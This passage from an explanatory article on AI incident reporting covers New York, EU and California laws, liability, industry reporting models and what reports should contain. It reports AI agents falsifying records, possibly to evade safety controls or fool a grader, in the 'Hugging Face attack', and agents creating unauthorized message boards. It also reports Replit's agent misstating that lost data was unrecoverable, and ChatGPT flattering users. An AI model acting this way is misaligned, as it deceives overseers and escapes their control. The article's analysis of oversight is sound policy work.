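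New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reports will go to the New York Department of Financial Services, which also investigated the Apple Card. Davis Polk notes that the department may accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard.

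Most of the famous failures would probably fall outside all three laws. ChatGPT's flattery and Google's advice about glue did not come from uses the EU defines as high-risk, and neither was close to California's threshold. An age cutoff in hiring software sold in Europe could be a reportable breach of fundamental-rights law, but only if someone established that the cutoff existed. The Hugging Face attack comes closest to meeting California's definition because some agents falsified their records, but lawyers could still argue about whether the agents were evading safety controls or only trying to fool a grader.

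The laws also don't require the usage totals needed to calculate incident rates. A California report must include the date, the reason the incident is critical, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to PolicyRisk. Article 73 doesn't require usage totals either. California will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries by January 1, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which models were involved or how many people used them. New York's new AI office can write rules, which might let it ask for usage totals without new legislation.

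### Why companies keep quiet

After eight years, McGregor says companies and governments have not collected and shared incidents alongside his database as he had hoped. He blames liability law. People who sue for damages must show that they suffered harm, and their lawyers look for evidence such as a company's candid account of what its product did wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which can describe the same events without calling them harm.

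Wei and Heim cite a survey of physicians that supports his explanation. In it, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of lawsuits. Companies that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, so a strict reporting duty could leave investigators with less to examine.

McGregor recommends that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it could also deprive injured people of evidence. The applicants suing Workday needed a court order to find out which employers had turned on its AI features. A better compromise would prevent plaintiffs from using an incident report as an admission but still let them demand the records behind it, including logs. Companies would have one less reason to stay silent, though they would still fear bad publicity.

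McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks that exploit an AI system, because officials have handled reports of software vulnerabilities for decades. This approach is politically realistic, but it would leave out nearly all the harms people have reported in credit, hiring and chatbots. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the competing terms for AI incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

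### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe each system by seven design choices:

1. Whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible.
2. Who submits reports and who receives them.
3. Whether reports concern safety, rights or security.
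4. Whether they cover only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards.
5. Whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
6. Whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous.
7. What the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or penalizing it.

A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. Aviation's best-known voluntary system exists for learning. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. Staff remove identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator copied the design, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, so a purely voluntary system for them could easily have similarly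 low participation.

Some evidence supports mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim describe a study which found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% under laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13%. Companies could exploit vague wording in AI laws the same way, for example by arguing that a model's deception was not aimed at safety controls.

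Limiting reports to disasters also wastes information. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI researchers had noticed agents creating unauthorized message boards. A system that collected near misses and hazards might have prompted someone to investigate in time.

Government hotlines will miss most complaints. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Chatbot companies are likely to hear about failures first, so regulators need a way to make them report the serious ones. Apple failed to forward tens of thousands of disputed charges to Goldman, which suggests that someone should also check that companies are passing on these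 reports.

Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their cases can't show how often such systems fail. They also did not compare the benefits of reporting with its costs. Routine audits, for example, might achieve more for the same money.

### What a report should contain

A person harmed by an AI system can describe what happened but usually can't supply the model version or the number of other users. With a workable form, that person could file a short account, and the company would have to add the rest later. The EU already allows companies to submit an incomplete first report. Each item in the table would have helped settle a question in a well-known case.

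| Item | Who supplies it | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs | User and company | Replit's agent wrongly said that lost data was unrecoverable and claimed it had "panicked" |
| Model version and settings | Company | Outsiders blamed one of Grok's instructions for its antisemitic posts, but xAI identified others |
| Usage totals | Company | Google reported violations per unique query, which doesn't give a rate per search |
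| How the case came to light | User, company or investigator | OpenAI's first set of transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, missed most of the Hugging Face attack |
| Verification status | Recipient of the report | Google said that many screenshots of its AI Overviews were fake, but outsiders could not check |
| Route to an investigation | Regulator | Only three of 12 test calls about hiring tools in New York City reached the right department |

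The logs should cover the whole conversation or task, because the cause may come an hour before the failure. They should include times, which the Hugging Face investigators had to estimate, and the company should keep a second record that the AI system can't alter. The system's settings matter as much as its version, because company details in the prompt changed the results of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, and Workday's customers decide which features to turn on. The company should also preserve the version that failed, because investigators may need to run experiments on it, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do with the model behind most of the attack.

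Usage totals should cover the same version and period as the failure and be counted in the same unit. For the ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI could have reported how many conversations used the new version before withdrawing it and, from a random sample, how many contained harmful flattery. Where possible, the totals should also be broken down by user group, because the test Dai and colleagues developed depends on each group's share.

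People who file reports should say when they noticed the problem and whether they had already seen news about it. Otherwise, an analyst can't tell how much of a cluster of cases is due to publicity, such as the cluster in the Human Line Project's reports. The recipient should record what it has checked, because confirming that a chatbot produced an answer doesn't show that the answer caused harm. The CDC's myocarditis reviewers kept a similar record.

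Reports also need to reach someone who can investigate them. Regulators could announce in advance that they will request a company's full records after a certain number of confirmed reports, or if a disproportionate share come from one group. New York's financial regulator made such a request after the Apple Card complaints, but nothing required it to. Under a published rule, it would have to explain why if it declined to do so in another case.

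### Costs and objections

Privacy is the most serious objection. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she had kept from her family and her therapist. Users would have good reason to fear a system that sent such conversations to a government, and removing names would not help much, because the details of a conversation often identify the person. It would be safer if the company preserved the full log and the regulator could see it only with the user's consent or under a legal order. The EU's July 2026 amendments let the AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain records. Anonymous reporting protects people more, but it makes verification difficult, so confidential reporting will usually work better for serious cases.

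Breaking down usage by race or disability creates another privacy problem, because the company must first collect or infer those traits. The same EU amendments do not require companies to look for bias, but they allow companies to process such data to detect it when other data is not enough, provided that the companies restrict access to the data and delete it afterward.

Investigations are also expensive. Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack took three investigators and about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. No regulator could examine every complaint that closely, so reporting rules should require full logs only for severe incidents or repeated reports of the same fault. Small companies might need longer deadlines.

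Companies that consider their usage totals trade secrets could disclose a range instead, which would often be enough. If a company disclosed only that a model had handled between 10 and 30 million conversations, analysts could estimate a failure rate to within a factor of three, which is much better than having no denominator.

A better reporting system can make a company look worse. A developer with a prominent complaint button will collect more reports than one that hides its form, even if their products fail equally often. Regulators can correct for this by checking a random sample of records, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they drew 100 messages to test their collection. Suppose a regulator samples 10,000 hiring decisions and finds 50 that the software got wrong, only one of which had led to a complaint. The regulator would learn that about 0.5% of the decisions were wrong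 and that only a few percent of the people affected had complained. It would also find errors that the applicants never knew about.
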